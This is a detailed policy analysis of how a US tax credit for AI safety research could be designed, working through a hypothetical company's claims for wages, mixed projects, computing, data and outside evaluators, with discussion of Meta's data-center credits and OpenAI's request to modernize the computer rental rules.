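Under the narrow rule for testing, a company can claim for changing an existing test only if it has recorded evidence that the old version was no longer reliable. That record helps to show that the work was research. But if the law requires reliable tests, the same record also shows that the company had to do the work to comply.

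Under section 45H, the Treasury had to decide, after consulting the EPA, whether a refiner's costs were "necessary for compliance". Engineers could work out what equipment a refinery needed from the limit of 15 parts per million, but no such number exists for a hidden-ability test. If an adequate test is for sale at $500,000, that price is a reasonable estimate of the minimum. If none is for sale, the company must estimate what the simplest acceptable version would have cost, and it will want the estimate to be low.

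A company's statements to regulators are a useful check on its tax credit claim. The company has reason to tell European officials that a cheap test would not have been good enough, and to tell the IRS that it would have been. The statute could require the company to attach to its claim whatever it told regulators about the same test.

Congress must also decide whether foreign law counts. If the exclusion covered only federal and state law, the example company would keep the $1.5 million because its duty is European. But a company that wants to sell in Europe would have to do the work anyway, so foreign duties should count. The IRS would need help interpreting them, so the Treasury could publish an annual list of the specific duties that count.

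### Choosing a rule

| Rule | Amount credited in new tests | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Credit all of it | $15 million | $3.75 million |
| Exclude every project that serves a specific legal duty | $7 million | $1.75 million |
| Credit only spending above the legal minimum | $9 million | $2.25 million |
| Credit required work only if the company finishes it early | $9 million, or $15 million if early | $2.25 million or $3.75 million |
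| Credit the legal minimum at 10 percent | $9 million at 25 percent and $6 million at 10 percent | $2.85 million |

Excluding whole projects is the easiest rule to apply, because nobody has to estimate the minimum spending the law requires. But it would deny credit for the extra $2 million that made the hidden-ability test more thorough. A company with money left in its testing budget would do better to spend it on a test the law doesn't require.

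A credit for early compliance would be useful when lawmakers announce a duty in advance. If Congress passed a law in 2027 that made a new test compulsory from 2030, a company that finished its version by 2028 could find flaws in the test before everyone had to use it. The credit's deadline should be at least a year before the duty begins, because companies have to start preparing before the duty takes effect anyway. The example company would not qualify, because its duty already applied.

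The lower rate would give the company $600,000 for work the law already required. Its main advantage is that less money is at stake in disputes over which work was compulsory. Reclassifying $1 million of compulsory work as voluntary would gain the company $150,000, compared with $250,000 if compulsory work earned no credit.

Crediting only the spending above the minimum is the best general rule, despite the difficulty of estimating the minimum. It could read:

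> If a company has a specific legal duty to test or protect an artificial intelligence system, it may not claim the credit for the minimum it could reasonably have spent to meet that duty. A duty that requires only adequate security or a general reduction of risk is not specific. This exclusion does not apply to duties that arise only from the company's own safety framework or from the conditions of this credit.

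Congress could add the early-compliance rule for new duties and an exception for small developers that shrinks as their revenue grows, as section 45H did for refiners. The example company is too large for that exception and too late for the early-compliance rule, so $9 million of line C qualifies and earns a credit of $2.25 million.

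## Dividing projects that serve both safety and capabilities

The preference training in line B can qualify for the credit by having a listed subject and a written plan, but those requirements don't determine how much of its $30 million counts. The same staff made the model both more helpful and more likely to refuse harmful requests. The company's credit could range from zero to $7.5 million, depending on how Congress divides such a project.

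To compare the rules, suppose the whole $30 million pays 60 people $500,000 each. The example leaves out computing, which needs its own measure because working hours are a poor guide to it. According to their time records, the 60 people spent 40 percent of their time on safety. Eighteen of them worked on refusal training, a distinct part of the project that trained the model to turn down dangerous requests. They cost $9 million and spent 90 percent of their time on safety. The other 42 people cost $21 million and spent about 19 percent of their time on safety.

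### Six rules applied to line B

In the table, *C* is the project's cost and *s* is the share of working time spent on safety. *C*₀ is what the project would have cost without its safety aim.

| Rule | Qualifying expenditure | Line B | Credit at 25 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant purpose | *C* if *s* is over 50%, otherwise nothing | $0 | $0 |
| All or nothing at 80 percent | *C* if *s* is at least 80%, otherwise nothing | $0 | $0 |
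| The same, retested on parts | Total cost of the parts where *s* is at least 80% | $9 million | $2.25 million |
| Division by logged time | *s* × *C* | $12 million | $3 million |
| Fixed share | 25% × *C*, if *s* is at least 10% | $7.5 million | $1.875 million |
| Extra cost | *C* − *C*₀ | $6 million | $1.5 million |

The dominant-purpose rule uses working time as evidence of purpose. Officials could rely on project proposals instead, but a project's spending would still qualify either in full or not at all.

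The extra-cost figure is half the logged-time figure because the two methods treat shared work differently. Suppose every 40 hours on the project included 8 hours on safety, 12 on usefulness and 20 on tasks that served both, such as building the software that collects people's judgments. If the company divides the shared hours in the same proportion as the others, 8 of the 20 go to safety, for a total of 16. Under the extra-cost rule, only the 8 hours spent solely on safety count, because the company would have needed to do the shared tasks anyway.

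### Shrinking a project back to its safety part

The retest in the table comes from section 41's shrinking-back rule. In the eCFR's example, a company develops a new carburetor and modifies an existing motorcycle engine to use it. If the engine as a whole fails the four-part test, the company applies the test to the next most significant part, which may be the carburetor. It continues until a part passes or the most basic element fails.

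The rule also applies to software. In another example, a manufacturer spends most of a project choosing among the standard settings of a purchased business system, which is not research. But it also has to invent a way to keep data synchronized between the new system and an old one, and its work on this, including testing several new algorithms, qualifies by itself.

Congress would have to add a second threshold, for safety, before applying this rule to mixed projects. The existing 80 percent threshold measures only experimentation, and nearly all of line B might pass it, including the work on usefulness.

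The company would also have to define the part of the project it is claiming. Refusal training can't be physically separated from helpfulness training because both alter the same weights. The company could argue that refusal training is a separate technique with its own data, and the statute should accept that argument if the records support it. Phoenix, the engineering firm, failed at this step because its time sheets were too vague.

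### Counting a whole salary at 80 percent

The United States already divides wages according to how employees spend their time. Under the Treasury regulation reproduced in the IRS's *§1.41-2. Qualified research expenses*, a company multiplies each employee's pay by the fraction of working time spent on research, or on directly supervising or supporting it. If that fraction is at least 80 percent, all of the employee's pay counts.

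If Congress applied the same rounding to safety time, all $9 million of pay for the refusal training would count, plus $3.9 million for the other staff, for a total of $12.9 million. The company could raise that to $15 million without doing more safety work. The project contains 24 person-years of safety work, and if 30 people each spent 80 percent of the year on it while the other 30 did none, the company could count 30 full salaries.

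The statute would have to say that the 80 percent threshold refers to safety research. Under the existing wording, an employee who spends half the year on safety research and half on capabilities research is fully engaged in qualified research, so the whole salary counts.

Several tolerances of this kind can add up. Suppose a whole project qualifies if at least 80 percent of its work is experimental and at least 80 percent is safety research. If 20 percent of the work fails the first test and a different 20 percent fails the second, only 60 percent is safety experiments. If the staff also spent only 80 percent of their time on the project and the company claimed their full salaries, safety experiments would account for 48 percent of the claimed pay.

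A better version of the rule would round up only when the rest of the employee's time went to ordinary duties such as staff meetings, so that rounding never turns capabilities work into safety work.

The regulation also lets a company use a different method of dividing wages if it can show that the method is more appropriate. A company will rarely do this unless the other method gives it a larger credit. A safety credit should therefore also let officials use a different method if they can show that it is more appropriate.

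### The 25 percent rule for software with two uses

The fixed share in the table comes from the safe harbor for dual-function software, which serves both a company's own administration and outside users. A safe harbor is a simple rule that a taxpayer can rely on in place of a harder test. The regulation's example is a program that costs $50,000. Half of that pays for a part that serves only outside users, so the company can count this $25,000 in full. The other half pays for a part that serves both groups, and the company expects outside users to account for 15 percent of that part's processing time. Since that is above the 10 percent minimum, the company can also count a quarter of the remaining $25,000, or $6,250, for a total of $31,250.

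Besides processing time, a company may use the amount of data transferred, the number of screens in the program, or another objective method that is reasonable in its industry. The company makes the estimate at the start of development.

No part of Line B is purely safety work, since even the refusal training was 10 percent other work. If Congress copied the software rule closely, the company would count a quarter of the whole $30 million. Some companies and advisers wanted a softer rule for software. According to the Treasury's 2016 explanation of its regulation, one commenter proposed treating software as wholly external if at least 80 percent of it was external, and otherwise applying the test to smaller parts. The current regulation has no such rule for dual-function software.

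Adding a rule to the safety credit that lets companies count a quarter of a project's remaining costs would be too generous. The company would count $9 million for the refusal training and $5.25 million of the other $21 million, for a total of $14.25 million, although it spent only $12 million on safety.

### How companies would draw the boundaries

A company usually decides what counts as one project, and it can redraw the boundaries without changing the work. Under the dominant-purpose rule, line B earns no credit as a single project. But the refusal training is so heavily weighted towards safety that the company could combine it with about $11 million of the other work and keep the safety share just above 50 percent. It would then have about $20 million of qualifying expenditure and receive a credit of about $5 million.

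The 80 percent rule leaves less room for this. The company could add nearly $1.5 million of other work to the refusal training before the combined project fell below the threshold. The more serious problem is that the company would have a financial reason to separate its safety staff from the people building the product. Some safety work is probably better when the engineers building the product also do it, because they can change the design early, and the credit should not discourage that.

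A fixed share favors very large projects. Suppose the company merged line B with $90 million of pure capabilities work. The combined project would cost $120 million and be exactly 10 percent safety work, so a quarter of its cost, $30 million, would count. The credit would rise from $1.875 million to $7.5 million even though the company did no additional safety work.

Project boundaries don't affect the total when a company allocates each employee's pay by time spent on safety work. The company would count $12 million of safety work as $12 million whether it called the work one project or ten. It should make the calculation separately for each employee, though. If it applied the project's average share of safety hours to total payroll, it could raise the amount counted as safety spending by logging many safety hours from low-paid staff.

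Companies could still exaggerate their safety hours. Moving one hour in every 40 from usefulness to safety would add $750,000 to line B and $187,500 to the credit, and an inspector would struggle to detect a shift that small. But the gain is at least proportional to the exaggeration, whereas near a threshold a few disputed hours can determine whether a whole project qualifies.

The extra-cost rule comes closest to paying for what the credit is meant to encourage. The state-aid rules for the cleaner factory filter use the same idea, and section 41 has a small example. Ordinary electricity for a research building does not count, but additional electricity for equipment such as a high-energy laser can count if the research required extraordinary spending on electricity.

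*C*₀ is hard to estimate. A factory can get a price for the cheaper filter, but nobody sells preference training with the safety removed, and the company would probably never release a model trained that way. The company would also want to estimate *C*₀ as low as possible. If it claimed that the version without safety would have cost $20 million instead of $24 million, its credit would rise by $1 million, and an inspector would have little to check the figure against.

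Division by logged time is therefore the best general rule, even though it means the credit covers some shared work that would have happened anyway. If a company has trained a version without the safety aim, perhaps as an experiment, officials should be able to use that version's actual cost instead. The company in the example has no such version, so $12 million of line B counts.

### The records a company would need

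The Treasury tried to require stricter record-keeping for the ordinary research credit but gave up. In 1998 it proposed that companies record the results of each experiment. After complaints, its 2001 regulation instead required companies to document their research at the time they did it. Later that year, the Treasury proposed dropping that requirement too, and the final version, published in the Federal Register (2004), added nothing to the general duty to keep tax records.

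That history suggests AI developers would resist a duty to log safety hours. But companies claiming the research credit already have to divide wages when employees also do other work, and a researcher's split between safety and capabilities is harder to reconstruct later than a split between research and administration. A weekly entry for each employee should be enough if it names the task and refers to the written plan. An inspector could check "Comparing two ways of labeling dangerous chemistry questions, 12 hours" against experiment logs, while "Preference training, 40 hours" would be too vague to check.

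The IRS audit guide tells examiners to look at payroll records, job descriptions, performance evaluations and calendars, and to interview staff where appropriate. The fraction excludes sick leave. Examiners should not decide from a job title alone, which is sensible here because a "safety engineer" may spend most of a month making a chatbot faster. Performance evaluations may be the most revealing records. If managers judged the refusal-training staff mainly on whether customers liked the model, the claim that 90 percent of their work was safety would look doubtful.

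For the research credit, wages can include the taxable gain when an employee exercises stock options, which for AI researchers could exceed their salary. The 2005 guide tells examiners to look at the work the employee did in the year the company granted the options. Suppose a researcher received options in 2024 for capabilities work, moved to the safety team in 2026 and made $2 million by exercising them in 2027. None of that gain should count as safety spending, even though the researcher now works only on safety. A statute should explicitly adopt this grant-year approach for stock options.

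### What Section G will show

Starting with the 2026 tax year, most larger claimants of the research credit must complete Section G of Form 6765, which breaks down expenses by business component. That breakdown could include a $5 million deception monitor in a single total without listing it separately. Small companies are exempt if they take the credit against payroll tax, or if they have at most $1.5 million in research expenses and $50 million in average yearly receipts and are filing an original return.

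For each component it lists, a company gives the IRS:

- the legal entity that did the research and its line of business
- a name or code that matches the company's own records
- the type of component, and the type of software if it is software
- wages, separated into research, direct supervision and direct support
- supplies, rented computers and contract research.

Direct supervision means only first-line management. It would include the leader of the refusal-training team but not the executive to whom several team leaders report.

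Hehle (2026), in *Section G Retires the Year-End R&D Credit Study*, warns that the spreadsheets and interviews most accounting firms rely on were not designed for Section G reporting. A safety credit would have the same problem, because staff would have to remember in December which of their hours in March they had spent working on refusals.

Section G has no column for the purpose of the research, so it cannot show how much of line B was for safety. It could still help an inspector catch inconsistencies. If the company reported all its preference training as one component for the research credit but claimed refusal training as a separate project for the safety credit, the inspector could ask for the records that separate the two. The company may have a good explanation, because part of a component can qualify when the whole does not.

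Some large developers will disclose much less. The IRS lets companies with at least $10 million in assets and suitable audited accounts base their claim on the research spending in those accounts and report it as a single entry. If that entry covers at least 80 percent of their qualified expenses, they need not list any other component. An AI developer could therefore comply with Section G while revealing almost nothing about its individual projects.

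A safety form should require a separate line for every mixed project, whatever its size. It would need the columns in Section G, plus columns for the date of the written plan, the safety share of each type of wages and the method of division.

Companies that correct old returns to claim a larger research credit already have to give more detail. Their refund claims must identify every business component involved and the research activities for each, along with total wages, supplies and contract research (KPMG, 2025). The safety credit should have the same rule, because a company that waits two years to divide its work between safety and capabilities will know which division earns the largest credit.

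### When safety and usefulness are one effect

Time records do not help if every hour serves both aims. Suppose the company spends $4 million next year on candor training, which trains a model to flag uncertain answers. This makes the model both safer and more useful for a patient who asks about mixing two medicines. Staff required to split their hours between safety and usefulness would have to invent the figures.

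The company would get $1 million if all of this spending counted. That is hard to justify, because customers will pay for a model that makes fewer things up. But giving no credit would exclude some of the most valuable safety methods, the ones companies are willing to keep using because they also improve the product.

According to The Tax Adviser, the software rule's 25 percent safe harbor is for software whose two uses are so interwoven that the company cannot separate them. On the same principle, the company could count a quarter of the cost of the candor training, or $1 million, and receive a $250,000 credit. The 25 percent figure is arbitrary, but it is predictable and leaves most of the cost with the company, which will receive most of the commercial benefit.

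The 10 percent minimum would not work, because a single effect that serves both purposes has no separate safety share to measure. The statute could instead require the company to test the same model for the harm named in its plan, both before and after the training. Since many safety benchmarks mostly track general capability, the company should also report whether the model became more capable in other ways. The fixed share should cover only work on the method itself, not the cost of building the whole model.

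In some cases the company can find an extra cost after all. Suppose it decided beforehand that the model would be good enough to sell once it invented no more than 5 percent of its answers to medical questions. Training reached that target after $3 million, and the company spent another $1 million to get the figure down to 1 percent. It could reasonably count the last $1 million in full and a quarter of the first $3 million, for a total of $1.75 million. An inspector should compare the 5 percent target with those for the company's earlier models, because a company that knew about this rule would be tempted to set a lax target.

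A project can also acquire a safety aim halfway through. Engineers might set out to make a model's answers shorter and discover in June that their method also reduces deception. Companies raised the same problem with the software rules, pointing out that development projects often change direction. The Treasury kept its rule of judging a project by its purpose at the start, because a credit cannot encourage spending that a company has already made for another reason. However, it treats later improvements with a new purpose as separate work. The safety credit should do the same. The company could then write a new plan in June and claim for what it spends on reducing deception after that, but not for its earlier spending.

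The rule for mixed projects might then read:

If a project serves both AI safety research and another purpose, a company may count each employee's wages only in proportion to the time the employee spent on AI safety research. If a single method serves both purposes and the company cannot reasonably separate them, it may count 25 percent of the wages for developing that method. In that case, it may also count in full any additional wages it paid to reduce a listed harm beyond the level it had set for commercial release.

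## Counting computing power, cloud services and data

A company can use working hours to split an engineer's salary between safety and capabilities, but not to split a computing bill. Line E of the example claim is $80 million of rented computing for safety experiments. Suppose $20 million paid for shared cloud services, where the provider gives the chips to other customers whenever the company is not using them. The other $60 million paid for a reserved cluster, several thousand AI chips that the provider kept for the company all year. Under the rules for the existing research credit, the $20 million probably counts and the $60 million probably does not, even if the researchers ran the same experiments on both.

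### What the research credit counts

Section 41 counts four kinds of cost: wages, supplies, part of what a company pays for contract research, and payments for the right to use computers. Supplies must be tangible and cannot be land or depreciable property, such as equipment that loses value over years of business use. A company therefore normally gets no credit for chips it buys, but might get one for renting the same chips.

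Congress used to be more generous about rent. The Tax Adviser's *R&D credits and the computer rental rules time forgot* explains that the original law of 1981 covered rent for any equipment used in research. In 1986 Congress limited this to computers, which were then so expensive that small businesses could not afford their own. The Treasury added three conditions in 1989:

1. Someone other than the company must own and operate the computer.
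2. The computer must be off the company's premises.
3. The company must not be the computer's primary user.

The regulation refers to "time-sharing", the practice of connecting many customers' terminals to one large machine. The Treasury has not revised it since. Applied to the ways an AI developer gets its computing today, the conditions give these results:

| Arrangement | Owned and operated by another? | Off the premises? | Is someone else the primary user? |
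|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cloud services, paid by the hour | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Reserved cluster in a provider's data center | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Another developer's AI model, used over the internet | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Rented software on the company's own servers | Unclear | Unclear | Probably not |
| The company's own data center | No | No | No |

Section 41 also disallows the credit to the extent that a company earns rent from equipment of substantially the same kind. If the company in the example earned $10 million by renting out similar chips, it would lose $10 million of line E.

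### Who is the primary user of a cluster?

The regulation does not define "primary user". The Tax Adviser considers a threshold of 50 percent of the time, by analogy with other tax rules, but points out that a cloud customer may be unable to check it. The provider's software decides which machine runs each job, and the customer may not know who used that machine the rest of the time.

The word "computer" is just as unclear. Suppose the provider's data center holds 25,000 chips and the company reserves 5,000 of them for the year. If each chip is a computer, the company is the only user of its 5,000 and the $60 million fails the test. If the whole data center is one computer, the company uses a fifth of it and the $60 million passes. A developer that rents an entire data center, as some of the largest now do, would fail under either reading.

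An inspector would probably prefer the first reading, because the Treasury wrote the condition to stop companies from claiming credit on computers they effectively owned. A cautious company should expect the $60 million not to qualify, which would cost it $15 million in credit.

This result is especially bad for safety research. Companies reserve capacity partly for security, since a model's weights are easier to protect on machines that nobody else can use. Under the existing rule, a company would receive 25 cents on the dollar for moving its deception experiments, including the model's weights, onto shared machines. Line D would then have to cover the extra security needed there.

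### OpenAI's request to the Treasury

In June 2026 OpenAI asked the Treasury to modernize the rule. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026), a column by the Drexel University law professor Andrew Leahey, supports the request. The Treasury could act without Congress, because section 41 lets regulations determine which computer payments count and does not itself mention premises or primary users. The Treasury does not appear to have responded publicly by early December.

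OpenAI had already asked for a much larger subsidy in the autumn of 2025, when it suggested in a letter that the White House work with Congress to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centers, server makers and parts of the electrical grid, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). The 2026 request is easier to defend because the credit it concerns already covers rented computers, but with a condition that fits badly with how companies now rent them.

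Leahey would replace the primary-user condition with a safe harbor. The tax authority would presume that a company is buying a service if the provider owns, operates and maintains the equipment, keeps it off the company's premises and bears the burdens of ownership. Officials could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the company bears the risk that the chips lose value, or that it is passing its own equipment through a provider with few real operations. Sales of similar capacity to unrelated customers are good but not conclusive evidence of a real service.

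The risk of losing value is a sensible factor to consider, but who bears it depends on the length of the contract. If chips are useful for five years, a developer that rents them for one year can leave when better chips arrive, and the provider takes the loss. A developer that commits to paying for all five years takes the loss itself, much as if it had bought the chips. A safety credit could apply the presumption only to contracts that cover less than half the equipment's expected life. The example assumes a one-year contract for the $60 million cluster, so the cluster would qualify.

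### Meta's "pilot models"

The rule about rent matters less to a company that can get credit for chips it owns. On September 30, 2026, The New York Times reported that Meta had been doing this for about two years. The newspaper relied on securities filings and four people who knew Meta's operations, and Dina's *Meta tells the IRS its AI data centres are experiments* (2026) summarizes its report.

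Meta classifies its AI data centers as pilot models. In tax law, a pilot model is a version of a product that a company builds to resolve uncertainty during development. It can be fully functional. If a carmaker builds a prototype to test whether a new frame is safe, the steel in the prototype can count as research supplies. Under Meta's approach, a data center is also an experiment that could fail, so the chips in it from Nvidia and other companies count as research supplies too.

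Meta's claim is weakest on the exclusion of depreciable property. A prototype is usually not used after testing, while a working data center serves the business for years. Meta declined to tell the newspaper what made its data centers experimental, so its answer to this objection is not public. Ehsan (2026), in *Senators Want to Know Why Meta Claimed $6.6 Billion*, concludes from the exclusion that the dispute is probably about the pay of engineers who design the data centers. That would be a more ordinary claim, but it conflicts with the newspaper's account, in which Meta claims the credit for the chips themselves and labels chips for AI data centers differently from its other chips.

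Meta's research credits came to $700 million in 2023, $2 billion in 2024 and $3.9 billion in 2025, a total of $6.6 billion. Meta has not disclosed how much of this is for data centers. If credits for its other research had stayed at the 2023 level, data centers would account for about $4.5 billion of the total. That estimate is probably too high, because Meta's other research has also grown. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a think tank, calculates that the 2025 figure is about a sixth of what the credit appears to cost the government in a year.

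Meta is unsure that the credits will be upheld. Its reserve for tax positions that the IRS might reject rose from $12.9 billion to $18.74 billion in two years, and Meta lists its research credits first among the uncertainties. The reserve also covers other disputes, so it does not measure the data-center claim. ITEP's *Meta’s Outlandish Tax Breaks for AI Data Centers* mentions another dispute between Meta and the IRS, over whether more than $4 billion of chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's compensation was a research expense.

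Seven Democratic senators wrote to Zuckerberg in mid-October, asking him to say by the end of the month how much of each year's credit came from chips, computing equipment and other materials for data centers, according to Gioino (2026), in *An $8 billion Treasury break helped bring Meta’s tax rate to 2%*. They consider Meta's claim a violation of "the spirit and, potentially, the letter" of the law, as Common Dreams' *Meta Under Fire for Exploiting Tax Credit to Save Billions* (2026) reports, though they concede in their letter that they do not know how Meta calculated its total. One of them, Peter Welch, separately asked the IRS how other large technology companies use the credit. A bipartisan group of House members also took up the matter, according to Wu (2026), in *Meta data center credits draw congressional scrutiny*.

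Meta's public defense is that it has invested $200 billion in research and development over five years, that it uses incentives Congress created decades ago, and that its data centers require real experimentation. The last claim has some merit because, as Ehsan notes, nobody had previously solved the cooling, power and networking problems of clusters that draw a gigawatt of electricity. That is a reason to credit the engineers who solve those problems and any equipment they use up in tests, but a poor reason to credit every chip in the finished building. Meta needed the chips to run its business anyway, and the appeals court in *Union Carbide* refused to credit supplies for the same reason.

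### What a safety credit should do about owned chips

A developer could use Meta's argument, almost unchanged, to claim a safety credit. It might describe a new cluster as a pilot model of a safer kind of AI system and claim the credit on $1 billion of chips. At 25 percent, the credit would be $250 million, five times what the company in the example would get if its whole claim succeeded. Other companies will probably try the idea too. According to Dina, the accounting firm EY, which audits Meta and approved the approach, has since pitched it to other companies.

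The statute should therefore deal with computing directly:

A company may count payments to an unrelated provider for computing used in AI safety research if the provider owns and operates the equipment, keeps it off the company's premises and bears the risk that it will lose value. This includes payments for capacity reserved for the company alone. Chips, buildings and other depreciable property are not supplies, even if they form part of a pilot model.

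This leaves developers that own their data centers with no credit for computing, although their safety teams use chips too. Congress could let them count a yearly charge for their chips. If a company paid $50 million for chips that last five years, the charge would be $10 million a year, and if safety experiments took up 30 percent of the chips' time, $3 million would count. Owners and renters would then get similar treatment, and owners would not need to sell a data center to an investor and rent it back to get the credit. One objection is that companies can usually deduct the full cost of new chips immediately, so owners already get help that renters do not. A yearly charge is still fairer than giving owners no credit, provided it replaces any claim for buying the chips.

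### How the UK counts cloud services and data

The UK extended its research relief to cloud computing and data licenses for accounting periods that began on or after April 1, 2023. Cloud computing includes storage, hardware, operating systems and software platforms, and data licenses are payments for access to a collection of digital data. The UK has no primary-user condition, so a company can count the cost of a reserved cluster to the extent that it used the cluster for research. All $80 million of line E could qualify. Purchased chips fall under separate rules for capital spending.

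Under the British approach, whether computing qualifies depends on what the company used it for, while the American approach depends on who owned the computer. Use is much more relevant to a safety credit, but relying on it makes the division between research and other work more important, because a cloud bill may cover both the deception monitor and the company's payroll system.

The UK generally refuses relief for data that a company has the right to sell or pass on to others. This stops companies from claiming for data they plan to trade. The same rule in a safety credit would also deny relief to a team that licensed examples of fraud, built a test from them and gave the test to other developers. The credit should bar companies from reselling the data but allow them to release it for free.

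### Datasets, labels and synthetic data

Suppose the company plans to spend $6 million next year on data for its deception monitor. It will license transcripts of real frauds, pay its own employees to mark the false statements in them, and use an AI model to write more examples (synthetic data). The model will run on shared cloud services.

| Cost | Amount | Under section 41 | Under the UK's rules |
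|---|---|---|---|
| License for the transcripts | $2 million | Does not count, because the data is not tangible | Counts |
| Employees' wages for labeling | $3 million | Count as direct support of research | Count |
| Rented computing for synthetic data | $1 million | Counts if it meets the three conditions | Counts |
| Credit at 25 percent | | $1 million | $1.5 million |

Excluding the license for transcripts used to develop a safety monitor makes little sense, because they serve the same purpose as a chemist's reagents, which count as supplies. But developers also license huge quantities of books, news and pictures to train their products, and a company could easily describe some of that as material for safety research. A safety credit should therefore cover data licenses only where the written plan names the dataset and explains why the researchers need it. If the company later trains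 a commercial model on the same data, it should have to repay part of the credit.

Whether labeling qualifies more often depends on who does it and where. Many developers hire labeling firms instead of using their own employees, so the cost counts as contract research, if it counts at all. If the firm's staff are in Kenya or the Philippines, the exclusion for foreign research probably rules it out. How that exclusion applies to cloud services is also unclear, since a researcher in San Francisco may be using chips in Norway. The statute should base the exclusion on where the researchers are, because companies often do not choose which data center runs a job.

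Most of the cost of synthetic data is computing. A developer that generates the data with its own model could charge the project the price customers pay for the same output, and so earn a credit on its own profit. Only the production cost should count. If customers pay $10 for a batch of text that costs the company $3 to produce, the company should claim $3.

### Metering safety experiments

Once reserved capacity counts, the company has to show how much of it went to safety. Computers make this easier than it is for people. On a large cluster, a program called a scheduler assigns chips to each job and records when the job started, when it finished and how many chips it used. The company could require researchers to attach a tag to every job that names the project and its written plan. The calculation is then

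qualifying amount = rent × (chip-hours used by safety jobs ÷ chip-hours available)

where a chip-hour is one chip for one hour. Suppose the $60 million is the safety share of a cluster that costs $100 million a year and provides 40 million chip-hours. Safety jobs used 24 million of them, capabilities jobs used 8 million, and the chips stood idle for the remaining 8 million.

The statute should specify that the safety share is calculated from the hours available, including idle time. If the company divided by the 32 million hours it used instead, the safety share would rise from 60 to 75 percent and the credit would grow by $3.75 million. There is a case for dividing by hours used, because some idle time is unavoidable and somebody has to pay for it, but this would give a larger credit to a company that reserved more than it needed.

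Tags are easy to falsify, since anyone can type "deception monitor" on a capabilities job. To make false tags riskier, researchers should have to tag a job before it starts, the system should record any later change, and untagged jobs should not count. An inspector could then pick 50 jobs at random and compare the code and data with the plan. Size is also a useful clue, since a job that ran on 4,000 chips for six weeks was more likely training a new model than testing a monitor.

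Tags cannot split the cost of a job that serves both safety and capabilities. Suppose the company trains its next commercial model in a single run that would normally cost $40 million, and adds a safeguard that keeps the model from learning how to make biological weapons. The scheduler gives the whole job one tag. If the tag is "safety", the company gets $10 million of credit for building a product, and if it is "capabilities", the company gets no credit for the safeguard. Dividing the run by the share of safety examples in the training data would not help much, because a small number of examples can greatly change a model's behavior, and some safeguards work by removing examples from the data.

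Extra cost is a better measure here than it was for wages, because engineers can run a short trial with and without the safeguard and compare the times. If the safeguard makes training 3 percent slower, it adds $1.2 million to the cost of the run. Only that amount should count, because the credit never covers training new models for release. A safeguard that doesn't slow training would earn no credit for computing, but the company could still claim the wages of the people who designed it.

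### A cap or a lower rate

Congress may still hesitate to give a 25 percent credit for computing, because the costs are large and a company can increase them much faster than it can hire researchers. Congress could limit the amount of computing that counts or set a lower rate for it.

| Rule for line E | Qualifying amount | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Existing primary-user condition | $20 million | $5 million |
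| All computing at 10 percent | $80 million | $8 million |
| Shared computing at 25 percent, reserved at 10 percent | $80 million | $11 million |
| Cap of $50 million on computing | $50 million | $12.5 million |
| Reserved capacity counts in full | $80 million | $20 million |

A cap makes the cost to the Treasury predictable, but it gives the company no reason to do more once it reaches the limit. The company in the example already spends $80 million, so under a $50 million cap it could cut its safety computing by more than a third without losing any credit. A lower rate is better in this respect because every additional experiment still earns some credit. It also makes false tags less profitable, because mislabeling $10 million of capabilities computing would gain the company $1 million instead of $2.5 million.

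Both would limit support for computing power, the resource that safety teams seem to lack most. OpenAI's superalignment team complained about a shortage of computing power, not about salaries. A credit that paid 25 percent on wages and 10 percent on chips would encourage companies to hire safety researchers without giving them enough computing power.

Line E should therefore count in full, for $80 million of qualifying expenditure and a $20 million credit, if the company tagged its jobs and an inspection confirms the tags. If it kept no such records for the reserved cluster, only the $20 million of shared computing should count, provided the cloud bills show which projects used it. The lower rate is a reasonable fallback for the first few years, while officials find out how often the tags are wrong.

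## Crediting payments to outside evaluators, nonprofits and universities

Line F of the example claim is $20 million that the company paid to outsiders. Suppose $12 million went to an evaluation firm for testing the company's models, $5 million to a university under a research contract, and $3 million, as a gift, to a fund that makes grants for AI safety research. If the safety credit borrowed section 41's rules, the two contracts would count at 65 percent and the gift would not count, leaving $11.05 million of qualifying expenditure. (This assumes that the testing is research and not routine.)

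### What makes a contract count

Under the Treasury regulation in the IRS's *Qualified research expenses*, a research contract must meet three conditions:

1. The parties sign it before the research begins.
2. The researcher works on behalf of the company that pays, which means that the company has a right to the results.
3. The company has to pay even if the research fails.

If only part of the price depends on success, the company loses the credit only on that part. In one of the regulation's examples, a company reimburses $200 of a contractor's expenses and pays another $100 because the research succeeded. The company counts 65 percent of the $200, or $130, toward the credit.

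A sound evaluation succeeds as research whether the model passes or fails. A developer that promises its evaluator a bonus for a pass could therefore argue that the bonus doesn't depend on the research succeeding and so qualifies for the credit. A safety credit should exclude the whole payment to that evaluator, bonus included, because a tester who earns more for a pass shouldn't be trusted.

Wages count in full, but the 65 percent share applies to the whole contract price, including overhead and profit, so a company can sometimes count more by hiring a contractor than by doing the work itself. In another of the regulation's examples, the contractor charges $300, spends $90 on labor, $20 on supplies and $90 on depreciation and overhead, and keeps $100 as profit. The customer counts $195. If it had done the work itself, it could have counted only the $110 for labor and supplies. The 65 percent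 share is less favorable to the company when it hires a nonprofit evaluator that spends nearly everything on staff. If $10.5 million of the $12 million contract paid researchers' salaries, the company would count $7.8 million under the contract, compared with $10.5 million if it employed the same people itself.

The U.S. Code has higher shares for some recipients:

| Recipient | Share that counts | Main conditions |
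|---|---|---|
| Any outside researcher | 65% | The three above |
| Research consortium | 75% | A tax-exempt organization that mainly conducts scientific research and is not a private foundation; it works for the payer and at least one unrelated company |
| University, federal laboratory or small business | 100% | Energy research only; a small business has at most 500 employees, and the payer owns less than half of it |

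If two developers jointly hired a nonprofit evaluator, the 75 percent share could apply, and $9 million of the $12 million would count. The energy rule is a better precedent because Congress could extend it to AI safety by adding one sentence. But Congress would have to tighten the rule's ownership limit, because an evaluator would hardly be independent of a developer that owned 49 percent of it.

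### Basic research payments to universities

Under section 41's separate credit for basic research, a company with a written agreement with a university can claim 20 percent of its payments to the university above a base amount. For a company that did not exist in the early 1980s, the base is at least half of the year's payments. If the $5 million university contract were for basic research, at most $2.5 million would qualify for this credit, and the company would treat the rest as contract research.

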